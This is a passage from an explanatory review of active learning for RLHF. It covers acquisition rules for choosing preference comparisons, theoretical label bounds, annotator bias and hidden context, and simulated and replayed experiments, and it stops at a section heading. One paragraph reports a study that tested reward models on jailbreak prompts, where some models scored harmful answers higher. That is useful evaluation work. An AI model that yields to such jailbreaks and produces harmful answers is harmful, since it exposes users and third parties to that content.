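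Expected information gain combines the two ideas. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

$$\text{gain} = H(\bar{p}) - \overline{H(p)}$$

Suppose every member of an ensemble gives one goldfish poem a 50% chance of being preferred to another. The label is unpredictable, but the expected information gain is zero because the members already agree about the odds. Now suppose half the members give one medical answer a 90% chance of being preferred to another, and the other half give it 10%. The average is again 50%, so predictive entropy is the same for both comparisons, but the expected gain from the second is 0.53 bits because a label would help show which half is right.

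A knowledge-gradient rule instead estimates how much one more label would improve the developer's ultimate goal. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) designed three such rules for ranking students' essays. One picks the pair most likely to change the ranking, another picks the pair that most reduces uncertainty about ranks, and the third picks the pair that best separates the scores relative to their uncertainty. In their simulations, however, a simpler entropy rule recovered rankings best except at the highest noise levels.

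### Finding the best answer

Dueling-bandit methods treat each comparison as a contest between answers that a user might receive, and aim instead to keep regret low. Regret is the total reward lost by giving those answers rather than the best ones.

Double Thompson sampling is a popular example. The algorithm draws one plausible reward function at random, for instance one member of an ensemble, and picks the answer that function scores highest. It then keeps drawing until a different answer scores highest, and sends the two answers to an annotator. In the earlier example, where the answers had estimated scores of 2.0 ± 0.2, 1.8 ± 1.0 and −1.0 ± 0.2, the method would almost always compare the first two and would not use labels to measure precisely how bad the last one is.

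This is efficient if the developer needs only the best answer, as in best-of-N sampling. However, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* argues that a reward model which identifies the best of three answers may still put the other two in the wrong order. That order matters when a policy is weak, because reinforcement learning then has to tell bad answers from slightly less bad ones. It matters less as the policy improves and stops producing bad answers.

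Favouring good answers can also lead an algorithm to choose uninformative comparisons. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) analyses methods based on optimism, which favour answers that might turn out to be excellent. In its example, one answer has a reward of 1 and two others have a reward of 0. An existing method called VPO keeps sampling the two bad answers because it is still uncertain how they compare with the good one. But it compares them with each other, which gives no information about how either compares with the good one.

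Li and Yan prove that with a probability of at least 16%, VPO's policy remains far from the best one for $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a maximum reward of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.02, that is more than 10²¹ rounds. Always comparing new answers with the starting model's answers doesn't solve the problem. If the starting model is poor, the new answer almost always wins, so $p(1-p)$ is tiny, where $p$ is the probability that the new answer wins. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so both answers improve as the policy does.

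Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, reach a similar recommendation through a different proof. They show that for a method based on Thompson sampling, but not the double version above, regret after $T$ comparisons grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per comparison halves each time $T$ quadruples. The proof allows nonlinear rewards but assumes that the family of functions the algorithm can learn includes the true one and satisfies a further technical condition.

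### How many labels the guarantees require

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, choose the prompt and the pair of answers whose score gap is most uncertain. They measure success by the worst prompt, taking the difference in true reward between its best answer and the one the trained policy picks. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this difference is at most

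$$d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$$

after $T$ labels. Here $\kappa$ is $1/(p(1-p))$ for the most lopsided comparison that the model allows, so it is at least 4, and about 101 if some answer could win 99% of the time.

Das and colleagues also prove that choosing prompts at random can fail badly. They construct a set of prompts in which all but one test the same feature, and the last depends mostly on a second feature. With 10,000 prompts and 500 labels, a random sample misses that last prompt about 95% of the time. The training data then contains no information about the second feature, and the reward model ranks the wrong answer higher on that prompt. They prove that the overall chance of this failure is at least 90%.

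The result is correct, but it depends on judging a policy by its worst prompt. In this example, random selection leads to the right answer on 9,999 of 10,000 prompts. A developer might still care a great deal about the exception if it concerned a drug overdose. The proof doesn't show that random selection does badly on average. Under random selection, random error also shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, as long as the sample covers all the features.

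Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, let the algorithm skip questions. Prompts arrive one at a time, and the algorithm asks for a label only if its uncertainty about the pair exceeds a threshold. The number of labels it ever requests is at most about

$$d^2/\Delta^2$$

however many prompts arrive. $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in reward between a best answer and any worse answer to the same prompt. If it falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the bound grows a hundredfold. Language models can produce endless slight rewordings of an answer, so the true $\Delta$ is probably minute.

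*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* asks for something stricter, a reward model that puts every pair in the right order. Its starting point is that a wide margin of error is harmless if it lies entirely on one side of zero. A gap of 3 ± 1 needs no more labels, while a gap of 0.1 ± 0.3 does. D-optimal design ignores this, because it considers only the widths of these intervals. The main term in the paper's label bound is

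$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda} \max_{z} \frac{\text{variance of the estimated gap for } z}{(\text{true gap for } z)^2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of labels that goes to each comparison, and the variance is for one label's worth of information. The bound is therefore low when most gaps are wide and high when the pool contains near-ties. The paper also proves a lower limit for any method that is reliably correct. If no true gap exceeds 3, $\rho^*$ is at most 2.8 times that limit.

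One example in the paper has $d$ comparisons that each test a separate feature. All the gaps are 1, except for one small gap $\varepsilon$. Reducing uncertainty equally across all comparisons takes about $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, whereas concentrating on the unresolved comparison takes about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 features and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the first approach takes about 10,000 labels and the second about 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

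This is a large saving, but the extra labels all go to the comparison where a mistake matters least. Misranking a pair with a reward gap of 0.1 loses a tenth as much reward as misranking a pair with a gap of 1, yet the objective counts each as one error. In a real dataset, many of the near-ties would be matters of taste, like the goldfish poems.

All three results assume that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model (or another known formula of the same kind), that everyone shares one set of true scores, and that the algorithm knows the right features in advance. Das and colleagues relax the linear form in an extension. The other main assumptions differ:

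| Result | What it guarantees | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | A small loss on the worst prompt | Limits on the size of features and weights; free choice of prompts and pairs |
| Ji and colleagues | Low regret from a limited number of labels | The same size limits; a smallest gap above zero that the algorithm knows; a known limit on how lopsided comparisons are |
| *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* | The right order for every pair in a fixed pool | A limit on the size of features; no exact ties; a known limit on how lopsided comparisons are |

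These formulas help explain what makes a problem hard, but they aren't useful for setting a budget. With 4,096 features, $d^2$ is 16.8 million, about twelve times the number of comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2.

The algorithms people run also differ from the ones in the proofs. Ji and colleagues say their analysis doesn't directly apply to their practical version, which trains on the model's own predictions wherever it is confident. That saves labels, but if the model is confidently wrong about length, the training will reinforce the mistake. The method behind the $\rho^*$ bound has to collect a second set of labels for all the comparisons it selected in its main phase, because its confidence formula doesn't hold when earlier labels influence which comparisons are selected next. The paper's simpler greedy version skips this step.

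### Random error and shared bias

The error in an estimated score gap has two parts:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{variance} + \text{bias}^2$$

Well-chosen labels reduce the variance. They leave the bias alone if annotators apply the same pull to every comparison, as with the length bonus derived earlier. Suppose the true gap is close to zero, annotators add 0.5 to the longer answer's score, and active learning gets twice as much information from each label as random selection does. The typical error, measured as the square root of the mean squared error, is then:

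| Labels | Random selection | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.504 | 0.502 |

The choice of comparisons matters with ten labels but makes almost no difference with a thousand, although active learning would still reach any given variance with half as many labels. A developer who measured accuracy against labels from the same annotators would see this saving but not the bias, because those labels contain the same bias.

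The most informative comparisons are also the ones on which bias changes the most labels. Suppose a bias towards longer answers adds 0.5 to the log-odds that the longer answer wins. If two answers are equally good, this raises the longer one's chance of winning from 50% to 62%, which changes about 122 labels in a thousand. If the shorter answer is better by 3 on the same scale, the bias lowers its chance only from 95% to 92%, which changes about 28 in a thousand.

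The factor $p(1-p)$ in the Fisher information is also the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve, so a small bias $b$ in the score difference changes the probability by about $p(1-p)\,b$. For a given feature difference, any rule that selects comparisons with informative labels therefore also selects those whose labels are most easily biased.

If annotators' pull toward longer answers is equally strong in every comparison, a reward model learns the same length bonus from close comparisons as from lopsided ones, even though the pull alters more labels in the close ones. For example, a 62% share of labels corresponds to a gap of 0.5 where the true gap is 0, and a 92% share corresponds to a gap of 2.5 where the true gap is 3, so both are off by 0.5. This arithmetic is even less informative about the final policy, whose behaviour also depends on how hard the developer optimises and what answers the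 policy can produce. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* leaves open how the accuracy of a reward model affects the language model trained on it.

### When the choice of comparisons changes the bias

The assumption that the bias has a constant size is convenient but not very plausible. Annotators may well judge by quality when the difference in quality is obvious and by length when it isn't. No single set of scores can reproduce that behaviour, so the reward model can only approximate it, and the approximation depends on which comparisons the model is trained on.

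Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a general proof that when the Bradley–Terry model is right, the choice of comparisons affects how quickly training finds the true preferences, but not what it finds in the end for the pairs in the data. When the model is wrong, training finds the closest available approximation, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

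To see how much this can matter, suppose that annotators add a full point for length when two answers are equally good, and ignore length when one answer is better by 2 points. In the lopsided pairs, the better answer is the longer one half the time. Now fit a single length bonus, keeping the quality scores at their true values:

| Share of close comparisons | Length bonus the model learns |
|---|---|
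| 10% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.66 |
| 90% | 0.94 |

If one comparison in ten is close in the pool but nine in ten are close after active selection, the learned bonus becomes about five times as large, and more labels won't reduce it. A rule that favoured close comparisons would instead reduce the bias if annotators relied on length mainly when answers differed a lot, for example because they gave up on reading a very long one. In theory, then, the choice of comparisons affects the bias, but finding out whether a rule increases or reduces it requires data on where annotators take shortcuts.

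Researchers who study adaptive experiments call this distortion active learning bias. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) finds that the bias is more likely when the model is wrong, and smaller when the model assumes more random variation in responses. Choosing comparisons adaptively may also make results look more reliable than they are. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite a warning from educational testing that adaptive pairing inflates the usual reliability scores for essay rankings.

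Their own proof that estimates converge under adaptive selection requires the algorithm to keep choosing some pairs at random. Including random pairs is sensible even when the proof's other assumptions fail, because they give the developer a sample that selection hasn't distorted, against which to check the rest of the data.

### Choosing annotators

An algorithm can also choose who answers. With the reliability numbers introduced earlier, one label from annotator $j$, whose reliability is $\beta_j$, provides this much information:

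$$I = \beta_j^2\, p(1-p)\, zz^{\top}, \qquad p = \sigma(\beta_j\, w \cdot z)$$

When two responses are equally good, the information in a label comparing them grows with the square of the annotator's reliability, so one label from someone with a reliability of 2 gives as much information as 16 labels from someone with a reliability of 0.5. A specialist at $125 an hour costs 6.25 times as much as a generalist at $20. If they work at the same speed, the specialist is better value on close comparisons when they are more than 2.5 times as reliable.

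On an obvious comparison, the order reverses. With a gap of 3, the annotator with a reliability of 0.5 provides almost four times as much information as the one with a reliability of 2. The more reliable annotator picks the better answer 99.8% of the time, which reveals little about the size of the gap. The less reliable one makes more mistakes, and their frequency helps show how large the gap is. This suggests that sending every comparison to the most reliable annotator wastes information as well as money, though the approach works only if each annotator's reliability is known.

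Choosing annotators can reduce bias in a way that choosing comparisons cannot, because people's biases differ. Suppose annotators' length bonuses average 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If $m$ people share the work equally, the typical bias in the pooled labels is

$$\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.5^2/m}$$

That is 0.30 with five people and 0.21 with fifty, however many labels each person gives. An algorithm that concentrates its questions on a few annotators it considers reliable makes this figure worse. If it also estimates reliability from agreement with the scores it has already learned, those annotators will tend to share the same bias.

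Liu and colleagues describe an alternative, personalised reward models, which use information about the annotator to predict that person's preferences. A disagreement between annotators then need not count as an error. The developer has to decide whose preferences the policy should follow, for example the average person's, each group's or each user's. This choice can't be settled statistically, but it determines which annotators are worth asking.

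### Differences that the reward model cannot see

Most reward models take only the prompt and the answers as input. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything else that affects a label, such as the annotator's income or the criterion the annotator had in mind. They prove that no method can always recover the average benefit of an answer from comparisons alone, even with unlimited labels.

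Their example of a college admissions chatbot shows why. Suppose that 80% of users are from high-income families and lose 0.1 points when an answer mentions the Pell Grant, while the other 20% gain 5 points. Mentioning the grant is worth 0.92 points on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons. If the low-income users gained only 0.2 points, mentioning it would do slight harm on average, but the labels would be the same. In this model people always choose what is better for them, so their choices show which answer is better for them but not by how much. The learned ranking does match the average benefit if hidden context affects every answer in the same random way.

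They also showed the problem on Anthropic's data, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, and one trained only on the harmlessness labels did so 4% of the time. For a model trained on both, without information about which label was which, the figure was 25%.

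Their result that a reward model ranks answers by Borda count assumes that developers compare all pairs equally often, which active learning deliberately avoids. In the earlier example, uniform comparisons rank B first, although A wins both of its head-to-head contests. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of Borda count. An active-learning search for the best answer would soon stop sampling C, which loses most of its comparisons, and would rank A first. Either winner is defensible, but a rule meant to save labels is a poor way to choose between them.

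Collecting more pairwise labels doesn't always reveal that groups of annotators differ. Suppose half of annotators rank the answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A. But the compromise answer, which nobody ranks last, is B in the first population and C in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general proof that pairwise labels can't identify such a mix, and that developers need rankings of at least three answers. An algorithm that picks each comparison separately and sends it to whoever is free won't collect those rankings.

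## Simulated and replayed experiments that report savings

Researchers who want to test whether an acquisition function saves labels in practice have to run it alongside random selection, preferably several times because results vary. Each run selects different comparisons and so needs different labels. With paid annotators, the experiment could easily cost more than the method would save. Most researchers who report savings have therefore avoided asking people for new labels.

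Some of these experiments use replay, in which the researcher hides the labels in a dataset that people have already labelled. An algorithm picks comparisons from the dataset, and the researcher reveals the recorded label for each one. The labels are real, so they contain the annotators' mistakes and biases. But the algorithm can pick only comparisons that someone has already labelled, so replay can't test a policy that writes new answers as it learns.

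The alternative is simulation, in which a model gives the labels, usually a large language model or a reward model trained on human labels. The model can compare any two answers in seconds, so the researcher can repeat the whole loop many times. The savings carry over to people only if people choose much as the model does.

### Two studies from 2024

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, simulated active learning for DPO, using GPT-4 both to label the data and to judge the results. They considered the cheaper GPT-3.5, but when they showed each model the same 50 comparisons twice, GPT-3.5 repeated its choice only about 60% of the time, compared with more than 90% for GPT-4.

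Under DPO, the policy implicitly gives every answer a score. Muldrew and colleagues' rule picks the pairs with the widest gap between these scores, which are the pairs whose winner the policy predicts most confidently. These pairs can produce the largest updates, because DPO gives a label more weight the more confidently the policy predicted the opposite. With a gap of 3, a label gets a weight of 0.95 if it contradicts the policy's ranking and 0.05 if it agrees. A variant first narrows the pool to high-entropy prompts, which the policy might answer in many different ways.

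They trained two models of about 800 million parameters each, one to continue film reviews in a positive tone and one to summarise Reddit posts. Each round added 128 labels. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's text to the untrained model's text for reviews, and to a human-written summary for Reddit posts, averaged over nine runs.

| Task and number of labels | Random selection | Widest gap | High entropy, then widest gap |
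|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews, 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews, 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries, 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries, 384 | 55% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

For reviews, the variant with entropy did about as well with 512 labels as random selection did with 768, a saving of a third. The advantage on summaries is less certain, because the standard errors are about one point. With only the first 128 labels, all the rules performed alike, as expected, since every implicit score starts at zero and there are no gaps to choose between.

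The rule should also become less useful as the policy improves. Pairs with a gap of 3 have an average weight of 0.41 if the policy misranks 40% of them, but only 0.14 if it misranks 10%. A pair with no gap has a weight of 0.5. Muldrew and colleagues stopped at 768 labels, which is probably too early to see this effect.

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) used replay in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*. Their pool was about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries that people had labelled for an earlier project. They measured how many of these labels a reward model needed to predict other human choices equally well.

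Choosing comparisons by expected information gain, the rule from the theory section, did no better than random selection on the Reddit data. Melo and colleagues put this down to labelling in batches. A rule that scores comparisons one at a time can fill a batch with near-copies of the same useful comparison, and about 30% of the prompts in these batches were repeats. Their own method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for variety:

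$$\text{score} = \text{expected information gain} + \beta \times \text{entropy of the selected prompts}$$

The second term is high for a prompt far from those already selected, as measured in the language model's internal representation. It doesn't depend on labels, so the algorithm can update it after every pick, while the information gain stays fixed until the next batch of labels arrives.

BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to perform as well on Reddit summaries, and 68% fewer when Melo and colleagues tested the reward models on summaries of news articles. The Reddit saving was about the same with base models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters.

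This is the best evidence of the six experiments here that savings can survive real annotator noise. However, the pool made random selection an unusually weak opponent. It contained only about 14,000 distinct prompts, with six or seven pairs of summaries for each on average. If the pairs were spread evenly, 10,000 random picks would cover only about 7,400 prompts. A developer collecting new data could avoid most of that repetition by simply not reusing prompts. (Variety can't be the whole explanation, since Melo and colleagues found that both terms of their rule contributed.)

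The label counts also leave out 33,000 labelled comparisons used to decide when to stop training. The experiments didn't include training a policy, so it is unknown whether the better reward models would have led to better answers.

### A tenfold saving at Google DeepMind

Asghari and colleagues report a much larger saving from the simulation described earlier, in which the algorithm updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. The policy, a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, gives sixteen answers to each prompt, which make 120 possible pairs. The reward model has an ensemble of 100 small networks, or heads, and each head predicts the chance that one answer beats the other in every pair. The algorithm picks the pair for which this prediction varies most across the heads.

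In one example, the prompt asked whether a remark about the water in vegetables was positive or negative. The lowest-ranked pair of answers was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the highest-ranked pair was "positive" and "Neutral". A label on the highest-ranked pair is clearly more useful. In another example, about a 1933 order against hoarding gold, both answers in the highest-ranked pair gave the same reason for the order. One added historical background and the other quoted the source, so choosing between them would be largely a matter of taste.

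Earlier methods of this kind tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with an "affirmative nudge". Normally, an answer's probability moves in proportion to $p - 0.5$, where $p$ is its predicted chance of beating the other answer. If $p$ is 0.7 for one answer, that answer gets a push of +0.2 and the other gets −0.2. The nudge adds a small constant to both, so a constant of 0.01 would change the pushes to +0.21 and −0.19.

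They don't explain why this works. A likely reason is that lowering an answer's probability shifts that probability to other text, which may be worse, and the nudge turns the overall push slightly upward. Using a lower learning rate or returning to an earlier version of the policy also avoided the collapse, but gave lower win rates.

The tenfold saving (fewer than 20,000 labels instead of 200,000) is based on the win rate against the Gemma model before RLHF, on 1,000 prompts not used in training.

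### Where the tenfold saving comes from

Asghari and colleagues tested four versions of RLHF, which differ in how up to date the policy is and in how the algorithm picks pairs:

| Version | Policy that writes the answers | Choice of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model throughout | Random |
| Periodic | Retrained after every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | Updated after every 64 labels | Random |
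| Information-directed | Updated after every 64 labels | Greatest variance |

The tenfold figure compares the first row with the last. Only the difference between the last two rows comes from active learning, because both update the policy equally often. Asghari and colleagues plot the win rates of all four rows and conclude that online updating and choosing pairs each help a great deal, but they don't state how many labels each saves. The two savings multiply, so if online updating alone cut the labels needed fivefold, choosing pairs would account for only a twofold reduction.

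The offline version is also a weak baseline, because Anthropic was already updating its models between rounds of labelling in 2022. The periodic version is closer to that practice, but at 20,000 labels it has not had its first update, so it is still identical to the offline version. Shorter rounds would have been a fairer test, although retraining from scratch after each one takes a lot of computing.

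The paper also projects a saving of 1,000-fold at one million labels, which is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's win rate $w$ after $n$ labels:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

For the saving to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for their method as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.5, the saving at a million labels would be about 70-fold. The projection also requires the offline curve to remain accurate up to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as the 200,000 in the comparison.

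The same simulated labeller gave the training labels and scored the final answers. It is a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google trained on real human feedback. To label a pair of answers, it scores both, turns the scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and picks one at random according to that probability. Asghari and colleagues argue that because the labeller is much larger than the policy, its choices are complex enough that the results are more likely to carry over to people. That is a fair reply to the concern that the task was too easy. Unlike real annotators, though, the labeller has one fixed set of scores, and its errors follow exactly the formula that the learning algorithm assumes.

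They also developed all four versions by trial and error, which is cheap with a simulated labeller. A developer using human annotators would have to buy new labels for each attempt.

### Choosing pairs with a wide gap in quality

Melikidze and colleagues instead simulated a developer who builds a dataset from other models' answers. Thirty open-weight models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, answered every prompt. An AI judge, Qwen 3 235B, rated each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following. When two answers were compared, the one with the higher average rating won.

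Each acquisition function picked one pair of answers per prompt. Melikidze and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset with DPO, and separately trained a reward model. Their two new rules, DRTS and the DeltaUCB rule described earlier, are both designed to pick two answers that differ widely in quality. DRTS draws a plausible score for every answer and picks the answer with the highest, then draws new scores and picks the answer with the lowest. Both rules build on the delta learning hypothesis that the difference in quality between two answers matters more for fine-tuning than the quality of either one.

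The gains below are in percentage points over the starting model. For policies, they are averages over four benchmarks.

| Rule | Judge's score, chosen answers | Judge's score, rejected answers | Gain, policy | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
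| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than policies trained on 60,000 random pairs, a saving of at least 83%. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset without active selection, a saving of only about a third.

The three rules in the middle of the table come from research on dueling bandits, and all three did worse than random selection for fine-tuning. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB are designed to find the best answers, and they did. But they then paired one excellent answer with another, and a policy can learn little through DPO from two answers that are almost equally good.

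InfoMax selects for uncertainty and failed for another reason. Small, older models occasionally write a good answer but often a bad one, so their scores stay uncertain. InfoMax kept selecting these models, and its dataset ended up with pairs in which both answers were mediocre.

Bandit rules can still be useful when the labels are used to train a reward model and the language model is left unchanged. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) got their best results in this setting with double Thompson sampling.

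### How far the wide-gap result extends

The size of the gain depends heavily on DPO. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the experiment with IPO and SimPO, two other ways of training a policy directly on preference labels:

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 4.6 | 12.3 | 16.6 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 12.8 | 10.3 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 15.8 | 18.1 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 12.6 | 17.5 |

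Random selection with SimPO produced a better policy than DRTS with DPO, so changing the training method helped more than changing the acquisition function. With SimPO on the full dataset, the wide-gap rules' remaining advantage over random selection was about the size of the variation between runs. They still reached their best results with far fewer labels than random selection did, but a developer who read only the DPO results would overestimate how much the rules improve the final model.

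A wide gap also requires one of the two answers to be bad. When DRTS could choose only from the fifteen largest models, the gain with DPO fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. With a pool of the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was 9.0 points. In ordinary RLHF, both answers come from the policy being trained, and sixteen answers from one good model may not include any as poor as those DRTS used.

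The reward-model results are less certain than the first table suggests. Melikidze and colleagues ran each of their rules five times in a separate check of stability. The average gains for reward models were 27.7 points for DRTS and 28.2 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the 27.8 from a single run of random selection. These repeats may have used settings tuned for fine-tuning, which would lower the reward-model scores, so the advantage in the first table could still be real. The fine-tuning gains held up much better, at 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB.

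As in the DeepMind experiment, the label count is incomplete. The heads that estimated uncertainty were added to Skywork Reward V2, a reward model that someone else had already trained, and the count excludes the data used for that training. A developer in a new field, where no good reward model exists, would start with much worse estimates.

The more basic problem is that a pair with scores of about 4.7 and 2 seldom needs an expert, or perhaps any person, to judge it. A rule that paired answers from a 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter one, and assumed the larger model's answer was better, gained 13.7 points with DPO without any labels, though it did badly for reward models. If easy comparisons are the best training material for a policy, the saving in human labels is real, but it is little evidence of savings on the difficult judgments that cost developers the most.

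### ActiveDPO and Swiss InfoGain

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ACTIVEDPO*, use the policy itself to choose which pairs to label. For each candidate pair, they calculate the gradient, which describes how a label would change the policy's parameters, and pick the pairs whose gradients differ most from those of the pairs already labelled. This is close to the D-optimal designs described earlier, with gradients as the features.

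Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO with three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on Reddit summaries and long answers to questions, selecting 50 of 3,000 candidate pairs in each round. Publicly available reward models, trained on human labels, labeled the selected pairs and scored the results. ActiveDPO generally achieved the highest average reward for a given number of labels, though the researchers don't convert this into a percentage of labels saved.

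Muldrew and colleagues' rule did well on Gemma but fell below random selection on Llama-2 after a good first round. Lin and colleagues suggest that it failed later because the policy's confident rankings were by then mostly right. They also expect acquisition functions to perform more alike on larger models and noisier data, both of which commercial developers have.

Their method may have a length bias of its own, because the size of a gradient depends on the length of the answer. They rescale all gradients to the same size to remove this effect. They write in one place that longer answers have smaller gradients and in another that longer answers have larger ones.

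In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated comparisons between 100 items with hidden scores, without using language models. Their method, Swiss InfoGain, is based on chess tournaments that match players with similar results. It chooses pairs by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that one item beats the other, so it favours close contests. Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairing with a Bradley–Terry model needed more than 17,500 to outperform it, which gives the reported saving of 86%.

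That figure seems larger than the theory can explain. Random pairs in this simulation would have an average $p(1-p)$ of about 0.17, against 0.25 for evenly matched items, so choosing close pairs should save at most about a third of the comparisons. Most of the reported saving probably comes from something else, such as how each method turns comparisons into scores.

The set-up is also very different from RLHF. Each item has its own score, and the algorithm learns nothing about items it hasn't compared, whereas a reward model has to generalise to new prompts and answers. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos acknowledge this and present their method as a way to assemble training data for a Bradley–Terry reward model, which must still be trained afterwards.

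### What a simulated labeller leaves out

Simulations favour active learning because a simulated labeller doesn't get tired. Many acquisition functions pick difficult comparisons, and a person may judge these less carefully after a few hours. If a run of hard cases lowered an annotator's reliability from 1 to 0.7, each label on an even comparison would carry only 0.49 times as much information, and a method that halved the number of labels would save nothing. Replayed experiments don't measure this effect either, because the annotators gave the recorded labels before any algorithm chose their comparisons.

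Simulated labelling also removes most of the disagreement between annotators. Melo and colleagues put agreement between human labellers in this kind of work at 60% to 75%. The Qwen judge in ActiveUltraFeedback rates an answer the same way every time. DeepMind's simulated labeller varies, but only like one person with fixed preferences who sometimes makes mistakes. Neither experiment can show what happens when annotators have different tastes and an algorithm decides which comparisons they see.

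Bias is the hardest of the three to detect because the labeller often also grades the result. A method that learns the labeller's preferences from a tenth of the labels will probably also learn its biases, such as a preference for longer responses, and this will be scored as a success. Replayed experiments have a milder form of this problem if similar annotators provided the training and test labels.

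Benchmarks with checkable answers offer some protection, and Melikidze and colleagues used two. On school maths, DRTS gained 5.7 points in the five repeated runs, compared with 2.4 for the single run of random selection. On instruction-following, the gains were 2.5 points for DRTS and 2.8 for random selection. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI model judges the answers, DRTS gained 24.6 points and random selection 7.7.

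## Experiments in which active learning did not beat random selection

The first doubts about active learning in RLHF came from an early RLHF paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They fitted three reward models at once, generated ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they needed, and asked people to compare the pairs on which the three models' predictions differed most.

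Christiano and colleagues tested whether selecting pairs by disagreement among their models helped by running the training again with random pairs. For this test, they replaced the human labels with synthetic ones taken from each task's true score. Selection helped on some tasks, but they report that on others it "actually impairs performance". They call disagreement a crude approximation of uncertainty and would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be.

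Another change, collecting all the labels at the start instead of throughout training, clearly did damage because the reward model then covered only part of the task. On Pong, some of the resulting players avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to very long rallies. Collecting new comparisons during training seems to have mattered more than choosing which ones to label.

### Ensembles that share their mistakes

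Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested active learning on text. They trained reward models with 417 million parameters, taking labels from the existing set of 93,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries that Melo and colleagues later used. For each label, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and picked one. They tested three rules for picking: choosing the comparison with the prediction closest to 50%, choosing the one on which an ensemble disagreed most, and a form of Thompson sampling. After 4,096 labels and five runs, no rule did significantly better than random selection.

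To find out why, they trained one model on all the human labels and used it as the annotator, so they knew the true probability behind every label and could measure the ensemble's error on each comparison. A useful ensemble would disagree most where its error was largest. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

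Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar. All of them started from the same pre-trained language model and differed only in a randomly initialised last layer and in the labels used to train them. If they all inherit the same error, their predictions agree, and selecting for disagreement misses it. The rule that picked predictions near 50% probably failed because people also disagree on many of those comparisons in this dataset, so another label adds little information.

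The experiment also gave any selection rule little chance to succeed. Even when trained on the whole training set, a model of this size predicted human choices only about 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. And because the pool was fixed, the algorithm couldn't get a new pair of summaries that would have settled its uncertainty. But active learning also failed with much larger models, where Melo and colleagues gained nothing on these comparisons until they added a bonus for variety.

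### A direct test on newer language models

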